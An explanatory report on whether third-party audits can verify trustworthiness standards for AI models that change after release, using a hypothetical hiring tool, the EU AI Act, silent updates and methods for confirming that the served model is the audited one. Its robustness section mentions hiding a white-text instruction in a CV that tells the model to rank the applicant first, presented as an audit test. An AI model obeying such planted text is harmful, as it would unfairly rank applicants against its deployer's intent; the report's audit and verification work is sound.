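# Third-Party Audits of AI Models That Change After Release: Can They Verify Trustworthiness Standards?

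## Trustworthiness standards, audits and models that change after release

In a third-party audit of an AI system, a body independent of both the supplier and the customer examines the system against stated criteria. Regulators and buyers want such audits as evidence that a system meets a trustworthiness standard, which is a set of requirements for AI to be lawful, ethical and robust for as long as people use it. However, an auditor examines one version at one time, and suppliers keep changing their models after release.

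A hypothetical software company sells a hiring tool that reads CVs, scores them against a job description and gives a recruiter a shortlist. The tool uses a language model that the company rents from a large AI developer. In March, an independent auditor runs several thousand test CVs through the tool, finds that the scores of men and women differ by less than the agreed limit, checks the company's records and signs a report. Employers buy the tool partly because of that report. In May, the AI developer replaces the model with a newer one under the same name. The software company has not changed its own code, but the tool may now score the same CVs differently, and employers cannot tell from the March report whether the new scores are more or less fair.

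The company in this example is invented, but New York City requires this kind of audit. Its Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The change in May would come well within a year of the audit.

### Where "lawful, ethical and robust" comes from

The formula comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent panel that the European Commission had appointed. The group presented its guidelines on 8 April 2019, after more than 500 comments had come in on a draft. Under the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a trustworthy system is lawful (it respects all applicable laws), ethical (it respects ethical principles and values) and robust, both technically and in its social environment. Seven requirements fill this out:

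- Human agency and oversight: the system helps people make informed decisions of their own, and a person can supervise it.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, and there is a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: the provider protects personal data, looks after the quality and integrity of its data and controls who has access.
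- Transparency: outsiders can trace how the system reached a decision, and people know that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with disabilities, and those it affects have a say throughout its life.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits people, including future generations, and does not neglect the environment or other living beings.
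- Accountability: someone answers for the system and its outcomes, auditors can assess its algorithms, data and design, and people whom it harms can obtain redress.

*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026), a philosophical study of AI systems that change while people are using them, calls this a life-cycle standard. The list supports that description. A fallback plan, a recruiter's power to overrule a score and a complaints route for rejected applicants all have to work when someone needs them, and a check before launch can only show that they exist on paper. The guidelines are more like the rules of the road, which apply on every trip, than a driving test, which a person passes once.

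They did not provide for an outside examiner, though. After a pilot that ended in December 2019, the expert group issued the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI in July 2020, a checklist for developers and users of AI to assess themselves.

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, turned much of the guidelines into law. Its preamble refers to them in several places. Under *Recital 7*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account, and *Recital 27*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, restates the seven requirements as non-binding principles. For high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools, Ferrario and Hatherley trace the requirements to binding duties on risk management, data governance, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Their list has no counterpart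 to societal and environmental well-being. The Act also keeps the life-cycle idea. Providers must carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing evidence about a system once it is in use, and a "substantial modification", roughly an unplanned change that affects compliance or a change of intended purpose, requires a new assessment. Most of this does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, amended the Act in July 2026, citing late standards and late national assessment arrangements. The duties for recruitment tools now start on 2 December 2027, according to the October 2026 update of a European Parliament Research briefing, *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published one of the harmonised standards that give a provider a legal presumption of compliance. It covers quality management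 in the provider's organisation.

### Conformity, certification, audit and evaluation

Conformity means meeting the stated requirements of a law or standard, and a conformity assessment is the procedure for deciding whether a system does. The AI Act's definition of conformity assessment, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, is narrower and covers only the requirements for high-risk systems. The definition does not limit the work to outside bodies. Depending on the system, the provider may do the assessment itself or may need an outside body. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product, system or organisation conforms, usually for a stated scope and period. The CE marking is the provider's own indication that the system conforms, though many buyers mistake it for a certificate.

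An evaluation measures something. For example, an engineer might send the hiring tool a thousand pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's first name and find that the scores diverge in 2 per cent of pairs. An auditor checks how the engineer obtained that figure, compares it with a limit fixed beforehand and gives an opinion on whether the tool conforms. Without a limit, the auditor cannot judge whether the tool conforms, however good the measurement.

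Usage is looser than this in practice. *AI System Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), treats audits as one kind of evaluation, alongside impact assessments, risk assessments and certification before release. The agency says an audit should at least be able to validate claims about a system's performance and limitations, and about the controls that govern it. Respondents to its consultation disagreed on whether independent audits are possible before people agree on criteria. Some warned of "audit-washing", the use of weak audit criteria to misrepresent a system's characteristics or risks.

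Who does the checking matters as much as what they check. The software company's own engineers carry out a first-party check when they test the hiring tool. An employer that tests the tool before buying it, or pays a consultant to do so, carries out a second-party check. The auditor in March, who belonged to neither side, carried out a third-party check. All of them could run the same thousand pairs of CVs, but they have different interests in the result. The software company wants to sell the tool, the employer wants one that works for its own vacancies, and a rejected applicant has reason to trust neither.

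### Providers, deployers, models and systems

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a model or system and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it in its own work. In the hiring case, the AI developer is the provider of the model, the software company that builds the model into a product is a downstream provider under Article 3, and the employer is the deployer. So the change in May came from a firm that the auditor did not examine and with which the employer may have no contract.

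From here on, "model" means the trained weights, the numbers that a neural network acquires in training. A "system" also includes everything around them, such as standing instructions, filters, data sources, tools and an interface. The line between the two is not obvious. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and its relatives, many of which described the model only as part of a system. They propose definitions for neural networks that are close to the usage here. In their definitions, a model consists of trained parameters and architecture, and a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs.

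Courts and regulators have already had to distinguish between a model and the system built around it. In a Chinese case about AlienChat, a companion app whose developers were convicted of producing obscene material, the court blamed the system's developers because components they had added around the model had elicited the behaviour. Italy's data protection authority also targeted the system when it blocked ChatGPT in 2023. OpenAI restored the service by adding disclosures, but Sun and colleagues point out that the personal data at issue may already have been embedded in the model, and the disclosures could not remove it. An auditor of the hiring tool faces the same difficulty. If women's scores drop in June, who is responsible depends on whether the cause lies in the rented model or in an instruction that the software company rewrote.

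### What can change after release

Model providers let customers call a model by snapshot or by alias. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, often with a date in its name. An alias is a name that can point to different versions over time, and the software company in the example was calling one. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) report in *Silent Updates* that customers of the Chinese developer DeepSeek have been able to call "deepseek-chat" without interruption since May 2024, while the model behind that alias has gone through several versions.

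New weights are only one way an AI product can change after release. Abraham and Bucknall sort changes by the layer of the product where they occur, and observe that current governance frameworks focus on the model while many changes happen in the system around it. The table illustrates the main kinds of change using the hiring tool.

| What changes | What it is | Example in the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
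| Weights | The numbers that the model learned in training | The AI developer points the alias to a newly trained version |
| Numerical precision | The number of bits that store each weight | To save money, the developer serves the same model with 8-bit numbers in place of 16-bit ones |
| System instructions | Standing text that the model receives with every request | The software company adds "prefer recent experience", and parents returning to work lose points |
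| Safety filters | Separate programs that block or alter inputs and outputs | A stricter drugs filter blocks the CV of an addiction nurse |
| Retrieval data | Documents that the system looks up before it answers | A new skills database lacks several foreign qualifications |
| Tools | Outside programs that the model can use | The model gains web search and begins to read applicants' social media |
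| Routing | The rule that decides which model handles which request | At busy hours, short CVs go to a smaller and cheaper model |

Even the owner of the hardware can miss a change to a model. During the experiments in *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026), which ran models on local machines, an automatic migration of model files replaced the weights behind two of the test conditions in the middle of a run, without any action by an operator. The study proposes recording the model's origin with every response and discarding any run in which that origin changed or is missing.

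Changes in numerical precision are easy to overlook because the model keeps its name and, in a sense, its training. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a technical report on an openly released model, describes public weights in a 16-bit format and a planned 8-bit derivative. It advises deployers to log the precision along with the model version, the prompt template and the decoding settings, which control how the model picks each next word. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a longer list for the same purpose, which includes retrieval and tool settings, safety layers and the names of those who may alter the system. An auditor who notes only the model's name has recorded at most one of these details.

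A change of any of these kinds is a silent update if it materially affects behaviour and the provider does not publicly disclose it with a named version and a date. Even a small change, such as an unannounced adjustment to a filter, can therefore qualify, while a complete retraining with a version number and release notes does not.

### Why not stop updating?

The software company could ask for the March snapshot and keep using it permanently. Ferrario and Hatherley reject a general halt to updates because the world keeps changing, and a system that doesn't change gradually stops fitting it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes how this happens: the data a system receives shifts, users adapt their behaviour to its outputs, and people find uses for it that nobody planned. In hiring, for example, applicants learn which phrases earn a high score, and new job titles appear.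 A frozen hiring tool could therefore come to exceed its agreed bias limit without any update, and the freeze would also prevent the company from getting a fix.

An update may fix a fault in the model. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language model systems safely, counts how often two consecutive versions handle the same request differently. It treats a difference as a reason to inspect the request, since the new outcome may be better. Announcing every change would not solve the problem either, because, as Ferrario and Hatherley argue, users would receive too many notices that mean nothing to them. Their case against freezing models is conceptual and does not draw on measurements of frozen systems. It is convincing against a permanent freeze but much weaker against a temporary one, in which a deployer stays on one snapshot between two audits while someone monitors the results. Deployers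 can do this wherever the provider keeps old snapshots available.

Can an audit of one version support any claim about later versions, and what else has to be in place before someone like the employer can rely on that claim?

Proposed answers tend toward one of two approaches. In a review-oriented approach, reviewers examine a particular model or system at set times and decide whether it passes. In the hiring case, the auditor would return after the May change and compare the new results with those from March.

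Under a systemic approach, the overseer examines the organisation, processes and surrounding institutions that build, change and monitor models. The overseer would ask how the AI developer tests and announces a new version, and who would notice if women's scores began to fall.

Both names are descriptive labels rather than settled terms. "Systemic" here is unrelated to "systemic risk", which in the AI Act means a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

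## Turning lawful, ethical and robust into criteria an auditor can check

Reviewing one version of the hiring tool and overseeing the companies behind it both require criteria more specific than "lawful, ethical and robust." The auditor in March could sign a report only because someone had already decided to compare men's and women's scores and had set the largest acceptable difference between them.

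### From principle to threshold

That decision took four steps. Someone started from a principle, fairness, and derived the requirement that the tool must not disadvantage applicants because of their sex. The third step was to choose a metric, a quantity an auditor can calculate, in this case the difference between the average scores of men and women. The fourth was to set a threshold, the value at which the tool fails.

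EU law mostly covers the first two steps. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for possible sources of bias in their data and to take steps to detect, prevent and mitigate it. The Act leaves much of the technical detail to European standards bodies, as the article *Standardised bias?* points out. So an auditor can check whether a provider looked for bias, but Article 10 sets no numerical limit on how much bias is acceptable.

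The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), the EU expert group's 2020 checklist, turns the seven requirements into questions. Some are very broad. McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, report that its only question on participation in design is a general one about whether stakeholders were involved. An auditor still has to test a developer's "yes", and the list sets no pass mark. Finch and Butt (2025), in *Gaps in AI-Compliant Complementary Governance Frameworks' Suitability (for Low-Capacity Actors)*, cite a finding that ALTAI overlooks 69 per cent of known AI security vulnerabilities. A developer could therefore answer every question without examining most of those vulnerabilities.

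Researchers have proposed many metrics to fill the gap, but their coverage is very uneven. McCormack and Bendechache started from 971 papers, based their main findings on 63 publications and sorted the criteria into 18 groups under the seven EU requirements.

| Requirement | Groups of criteria | Metrics in the literature up to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Group; individual and counterfactual; intersectional; complex; inclusive design and participation | Many for groups and individuals, none established for accessible design |
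| Transparency | Data; model; outcome | A few for data, none specifically for outcomes |
| Human agency and oversight | Human control; relationship between people and the system | Few; mostly questionnaires |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy; data governance | Several for privacy, few for governance |
| Technical robustness and safety | Safety and risk; robustness | Many, but no comprehensive list for AI |
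| Accountability | Auditability; risk management | Almost none; mostly checks of documents |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Societal impact; sustainability | None |

There was therefore nothing to standardise for societal and environmental well-being. Even where metrics exist, researchers disagree on which to use. *Ethical AI Governance* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024), a review of evaluation methods, narrowed 392 papers to 34 and found inconsistent criteria even among similar methods in similar industries. The most common methods were conceptual, meaning their inventors had not tested them or had not explained how to carry them out.

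Thresholds are even rarer. The longer review describes one fairness metric for loan approvals with suggested acceptable levels. It also describes a risk index that combines the severity, likelihood and detectability of a failure, and specifies which results are tolerable and which require immediate termination. Applying either set of thresholds to a hiring tool would need new justification, because wrongly refusing a loan and wrongly rejecting a job application cause different kinds of harm.

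### Lawful

Most evidence that a system is lawful is in documents and logs. For the hiring tool, an auditor would want to see where the data came from, the legal basis for processing applicants' details, the technical documentation that the AI Act requires and the logs of what the tool did. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a bank's software and compliance teams on a very similar case, in which a rented model reads CVs, scores applicants and helps draw up the shortlist. The paper turns Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, and its annex on documentation, into a checklist of requirements and guiding questions.

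The checklist does not settle whether the tool is lawful. Punzi and colleagues call compliance with the Act's technical requirements only a first level of conformity, since employment and anti-discrimination law apply as well. They also point out that the software company is responsible for the finished tool's compliance, but the AI developer holds some of the evidence and may not share it.

An auditor can count missing records and test whether the logs are complete. Other questions require legal judgement, such as whether the company had a good enough reason to collect an applicant's date of birth or whether an employer can justify a difference between men and women. The auditor can give an opinion on these questions, but a court may disagree.

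Findings about past conduct last the longest. If the software company lawfully obtained the CVs used to develop the tool, no update can change that. But the finding covers only those CVs. If the next version uses new ones, the auditor has to check those too, and if the model gains web search and starts reading applicants' social media, the company is collecting data that the auditor never considered. A finding that the tool does not discriminate is much less durable because it depends on how the tool treats applicants now. The May update could make it false even if the company collected no new data.

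### Ethical

An auditor can measure some of the ethical requirements, for example by changing the first name on a CV to see whether the score changes, asking rejected applicants whether they understood the explanation, or counting how often recruiters overrule the tool. Other evidence comes from records, such as minutes of a meeting with disability groups about the application form.

The hard part is choosing what to measure. Suppose a job requires a licence held by 50 per cent of male applicants and 30 per cent of female applicants. A tool that shortlists all the licence holders and no one else treats qualified applicants alike, but it selects women at a lower rate than men. To equalise the rates, it would have to pass over qualified men or shortlist women who cannot legally do the job. Treating qualified people alike and selecting both groups at the same rate are both reasonable definitions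 of fairness, and no further testing will show which one is right. McCormack and Bendechache conclude in *Ethical AI Governance* that a person has to decide what is fair for each use.

Requirements can also conflict. Differential privacy protects the people in a dataset by adding randomness, and a parameter called epsilon controls how much. A lower epsilon gives more privacy and less accuracy. An auditor can verify the value of epsilon, but someone has to decide how many wrongly rejected applicants are acceptable for a given amount of privacy.

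Surveys of users' trust are weak evidence that a system is transparent, though researchers often use them to assess this. Better explanations do tend to go with more trust, but recruiters can also trust a tool that is wrong, so I would not accept a trust survey as proof that they understand it.

An update can overturn most of the measured findings. It can also weaken human oversight in a way that tests of the model would miss. A recruiter who has learned that the old version undervalues foreign degrees knows when to overrule it, but the new version may have a different weakness that the recruiter doesn't know about. The minutes of the meeting with disability groups remain genuine, but the design they discussed may no longer exist.

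### Robust

Engineers can measure more of robustness than of lawfulness or ethics, but the results go out of date soonest. McCormack and Bendechache summarise three kinds of method for neural networks from an international technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1. Statistical methods compare a property of the system with a target, formal methods check performance against fixed metrics, and empirical methods try the system out in real or simulated conditions. For the hiring tool, an auditor might submit CVs with unusual layouts, send the same CV twenty times to check that the score is stable, or hide an instruction in white text telling the model to rank the applicant first.

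Accuracy is hard to define. Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Impermanence*, an interview study of AI assessment, that AI systems often lack a precise definition of how they should behave, and that the applicable requirements vary with context. A CV has no correct score, so in practice a hiring tool counts as accurate if it agrees with experienced recruiters. If those recruiters favoured men, a tool that copied them would pass the accuracy test but fail the fairness test. Someone also has to decide how many errors are acceptable, which depends on how the errors affect applicants.

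New weights, a new filter or lower numerical precision can invalidate any of these test results. Model updates are less likely to invalidate findings about a fallback plan. For example, the May update doesn't change whether the employer has enough staff to read CVs by hand when the tool fails, though cuts to its recruitment team may.

### A worked example: the impact ratio

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate. Suppose the hiring tool shortlists 300 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men. The selection rates are 30 and 40 per cent, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. That is below the customary threshold of 0.8, a rule of thumb from guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Auditors calculate the same ratio in the yearly bias audits that New York City requires.

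The software company then rewrites an instruction, and the tool shortlists 350 women and 400 men from the same 2,000 CVs. The ratio rises to 0.875, so the tool passes. It also passes on age, selecting 39 per cent of applicants under 45 and 36 per cent of those 45 and over, a ratio of 0.92. The results are less reassuring when applicants are grouped by both sex and age.

| | Under 45 | 45 and over | All ages |
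|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 210 of 500 (42%) | 140 of 500 (28%) | 350 of 1,000 (35%) |
| Men | 180 of 500 (36%) | 220 of 500 (44%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |

The tool selects 28 per cent of older women and 44 per cent of older men, a ratio of 0.64. Intersectional metrics, which consider several protected characteristics together, are designed to detect such disparities.

Even a tool that passed for every subgroup could be unlawful. It might reject one woman because her CV mentions maternity leave, and she could have a claim whatever the ratio for women as a whole. Under the US guidelines, differences too small to fail the 0.8 rule can still count as evidence of discrimination, and EU law on indirect discrimination sets no fixed ratio. The company might also have reached 0.875 by unlawful means. Adding points to every woman's score would raise the ratio, but US law has barred employers from adjusting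 employment test scores by sex since 1991. A tool that fails may still be lawful, for example if the job really requires a licence that fewer women hold.

The impact ratio is even weaker evidence that a tool is ethical. A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1 but be useless to everyone. The ratio also can't show whether a blind applicant can fill in the form or whether anyone reads the complaints.

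The ratio also depends on choices unrelated to the model. With only ten women and ten men, one more woman on the shortlist can move the ratio from 0.75 to 1. An employer that shortlists the top tenth of applicants may get a different ratio from one that shortlists the top third, even with the same scores. To keep two auditors from reaching opposite verdicts on the same version, a criterion has to specify the groups, the test CVs, the shortlisting cut-off and the minimum sample size, as well as the minimum ratio of 0.8.

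### European product standards in late 2026

In the EU, harmonised standards are supposed to supply much of this detail. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing them in a joint committee at the European Commission's request. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard against the AI Act and, if satisfied, submits the reference to the Official Journal. The standard carries a presumption of conformity only after that step.

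Only the quality-management standard, EN 18286, had completed this process by October 2026, and an auditor cannot use it to decide whether a shortlist is fair. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July and that it took effect on 14 October.

The standards for the product itself were still drafts. The table starts from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal. The later or more detailed entries come from CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, and two listings by the German standards body DIN, *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

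| Draft | Subject | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | German comment period scheduled for 11 September to 11 November 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Public enquiry from 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In development in July 2026 |
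| prEN 18283 | Bias | Working draft in March 2026; German publication of a draft planned for November |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | In development in July 2026 |

The plan has changed. In February, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) described prEN 18229-2 as a standard on accuracy and robustness. By July, that number referred to a transparency standard, and the Luxembourg data sheet listed no general draft on accuracy and robustness among its main projects.

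The bias draft matters most for the hiring tool, but its scope may be too narrow for auditors. ETUC describes the draft as covering bias that the provider or deployer did not intend, judged against their own specifications for the system. If the software company deliberately set the tool to prefer recent experience, and parents returning to work lost points as a result, an auditor might have to find a criterion in discrimination law.

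Under an exceptional procedure meant to speed up standards development, a draft that passes its public enquiry can skip the final vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A standard could therefore come into use before the committee has resolved known objections. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the procedure applies to six of the most delayed drafts, with a target of the last quarter of 2026. The quality-management draft failed to win enough support at its enquiry in January and drew 1,288 comments.

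A non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission was not doing enough to make the private bodies that write these standards work openly and inclusively. In a decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards, but urged it to press the bodies for more transparency.

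In the meantime, auditors have to assemble criteria from other places. They can use the AI Act's own requirements because, as Nannini and colleagues point out, the text is fixed even while the standards change. International standards already exist for the treatment of unwanted bias, the robustness of neural networks, data quality and transparency. McCormack and Bendechache list other tools in common use, including ALTAI, the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, and free software that calculates fairness metrics, such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn. ETSI, a third European standards body, has published a method for continuous auditing. None of these gives a provider the AI Act's presumption of conformity. Researchers who used AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn against age bias in job selection also found that they took too much human effort to be practical.

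### Do written criteria go out of date?

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that finishing the standards would not solve the problem. It considers fixed audit standards for AI actively harmful because they quickly go out of date and different bodies produce inconsistent ones. Its main example is ChatGPT, which moved to a new underlying model and then gained image input and image generation in less than a year. An audit standard that suited the original release would have been insufficient by the end of 2023. New uses can also make a standard insufficient. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT began using several instances of a language model to carry out multi-step plans, a risk that no internal audit of the model had tested for.

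The second complaint, about the number of standards, has some support. In July 2026, Portail Qualité counted 44 published AI standards and 48 in development from the main international committee, and 18 published and 35 in development from the European one. But these counts don't prove that the standards are inconsistent, since many of them cover different subjects.

Manheim and colleagues propose an AI Audit Standards Board, a permanent body that would write audit methods and keep revising them. It would extend audits from the finished model to the whole process, from data collection to monitoring after release. It would also try to change what they see as a culture of complacency about safety, and give a say to people harmed by AI systems as well as to developers and regulators. They draw on financial accounting, aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, which all have bodies that maintain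 standards. They also warn of problems from those fields, where drug regulators in different countries have duplicated each other's work and industries have captured their regulators.

The case for such a board rests on analogy, because nobody has yet tried one for AI. But the European timetable supports the worry about speed. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC were about to open the enquiry on the quality-management standard, and the standard took effect almost a year later. Manheim and colleagues doubt that a standard written today will still be sufficient after a year.

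The argument for a board is much stronger for revising test methods than for revising limits on outcomes. A list of known attacks goes out of date whenever someone invents a new one, but the impact ratio depends only on who gets onto the shortlist, so it means the same thing whichever model does the scoring.

There is also a good case for keeping the criteria fixed. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) makes the usual argument that harmonised standards create legal certainty and help engineers turn regulation into practice. The software company can find out what it must achieve before it builds the tool, and a rejected applicant's lawyer can check the auditor's verdict against a published text. Fixed criteria also make it easier to compare audits of a model that keeps changing. If a board raised the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 between March and May, a tool with a ratio of 0.85 would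 pass in March and fail in May without having changed at all. A board could avoid this by dating each edition of its criteria and having auditors apply both the old and new editions to the first version of the tool they examine after the criteria change.

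## Establishing that the audited version is the one in use

Even if the criteria are precise, an employer relying on the March report needs to know whether the hiring tool still runs the version the auditor tested. To show this, the report must name a snapshot, the results must come from that snapshot, and something besides the AI developer's word must link the snapshot to the answers customers receive. Abraham and Bucknall call this a chain of custody, a legal term for a record of who has held a piece of evidence.

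An audit report can fail to describe the model in use for several reasons. If the auditor recorded an alias, the report no longer identifies the audited model once the developer points the alias to a different one. If the developer ran its safety tests on an earlier build, or with the filters off, the results describe a product that no customer uses. Even when the report names the right snapshot, the developer or a cloud company reselling the model may serve a compressed copy or add a new filter.

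### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall checked how much of this chain an outsider can follow using public documents and ordinary access to a provider's API, the interface customers' programs use to send requests to a model. They scored nine providers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts (AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate), which serve models from several developers.

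The scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models and the link between safety tests and versions. Hosts get four questions of their own. One rater did all the scoring, using more than 270 pieces of evidence, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores. The providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4 per cent, with Meta lowest at 8 and OpenAI highest at 23.

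| What an outsider can find | Providers (of nine) |
|---|---|
| Model identifiers with a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases point to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the snapshot tested | 1 |
| A way to verify that the API serves the evaluated snapshot | 0 |
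| A content policy tied to a particular version | 0 |
| Terms that permit outside benchmarking | 3 |

Most providers publish safety results, but outsiders can't connect them to the model the API serves. Only Anthropic names the snapshot it tested, and it does so only in part. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 describes evaluations of the final released snapshot, but some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest found across several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. The maximum is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but an auditor can't treat it as a measurement of the released version.

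Hosts also differ in how they serve the same model, so an audit of it at one host may not hold at another. By default, Azure OpenAI applies a content filter that OpenAI's own API does not have. AWS Bedrock listed Claude 3 Haiku until 10 September 2026, 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own API. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it serves each model.

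The study measures what providers disclose. A zero means that the rater found no public evidence, so a provider with a zero could still keep excellent internal records. Nobody has measured how closely a second rater would agree. The scores also cover only one period, and Meta's API was behind a waiting list for part of it. The zeros in the table are more reliable than the total scores, because Abraham and Bucknall searched for a counterexample to each zero, while the totals depend on how many points each question carries.

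### GPT-5 and deepseek-chat

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, its published safety report on the model, gives safety scores by category for several variants, including "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Those names refer to families of models, while API customers call dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card does not state which snapshot produced the scores. An auditor could guess from the dates, but a guess would not show that a particular hiring tool runs the model OpenAI tested.

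In nineteen months, DeepSeek documented ten releases under the alias "deepseek-chat" in its public notes. At that rate, a tool that called the alias would use about six models between yearly audits. Because the releases were documented, they were not silent updates in the strict sense, but a customer that saved only the alias would still need to match its records against the release dates to find out which model had scored a given applicant.

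### Contract terms that restrict testing

An auditor could test the served model directly, but the terms of six of the nine providers may forbid it. Cohere bans using its service for benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict competitive use in wording that could also cover benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall count both kinds of clause as restrictions. This is a strict reading of the competitive-use clauses, since an auditor does not normally compete with the provider. Still, in July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under its competitive-use clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among the reasons.

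A developer can be open on paper without permitting testing. Cohere has the highest percentage score of the nine because two questions about chatbots did not apply to it. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for auditors and researchers who benchmark in good faith, along with triggers for disclosure and re-evaluation. Until something like that safe harbour exists, the auditor of the hiring tool needs written permission from both the AI developer and the software company.

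### Content hashes

A content hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the string. An auditor can calculate the hash of the model's weights during the audit and print it in the report, and anyone who later has the file can recalculate the hash and compare the two.

Replicate already identifies each deployment by a content hash and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator who records the hash can call the same version again months later. A hash is a much better label than a name like "gpt-5-main", but a customer who never sees the file still has to trust the host to run the version it identifies.

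Even a matching hash is weak evidence of quality, because a hash identifies a program without guaranteeing anything about how it behaves (Imamura, 2026, *Attestable Audit*). It also covers only the files that went into it. If the auditor hashed only the weights, the software company could rewrite its instructions to the model, add a filter or send short CVs to a cheaper model without changing the hash. The auditor can also hash the instructions and filter settings if the companies hand them over.

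Hashing the weights adds little overhead because a server needs to do it only once, when it starts, as in the design that *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes.

### A version record with every response

The software company can also save the model identifier that the API returns with each response, which would require almost nothing beyond storage. In the hiring example, such a log could have shown the day in May when the alias moved to the new model, and therefore which applicants that model scored.

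The log proves only what the provider reported at the time. None of the nine providers offers a public way to check that the weights, instructions and filters match the identifier. They also don't disclose in their responses how they routed a request, so a switch to a smaller model at busy hours might leave no trace.

A digital signature would make the record harder to alter or deny, but the record could still be false. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a signed receipt comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. Signed records are still useful against honest mistakes, and an auditor can hold a provider to them if other evidence contradicts them.

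### Statistical fingerprints

Outsiders can also look for changes in what the API returns. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected about ten continuations of each of 25 Wikipedia passages from an API and the same number from a trusted copy of the model. They compared the texts token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) and counted the positions where two texts agree. Their test statistic is

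D = (average agreement within the API's texts) + (average agreement within the trusted texts) − 2 × (average agreement between the two sets).

If both sets come from the same model, D should be close to zero. Recalculating D many times on samples that all came from the trusted copy showed how large it could get by chance. In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent, meaning that it typically caught a compressed or otherwise altered model about three times in four. In summer 2024, the researchers applied it to 31 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, that served Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar, and eleven of the endpoints differed from the weights that Meta had released.

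This comparison needs a trusted copy, which an auditor of a closed model doesn't have. The auditor can instead collect samples from the API during the audit and use those as the reference. A later test can show that the model has changed since the audit, but not that the audited model was the one the developer named.

Some APIs also return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each candidate for the next token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the letter "x" and asked for one token in reply. They averaged each candidate's value across requests, because the values fluctuate even when nothing has changed. A shift in the averages reveals a change as small as one step of further training. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method.

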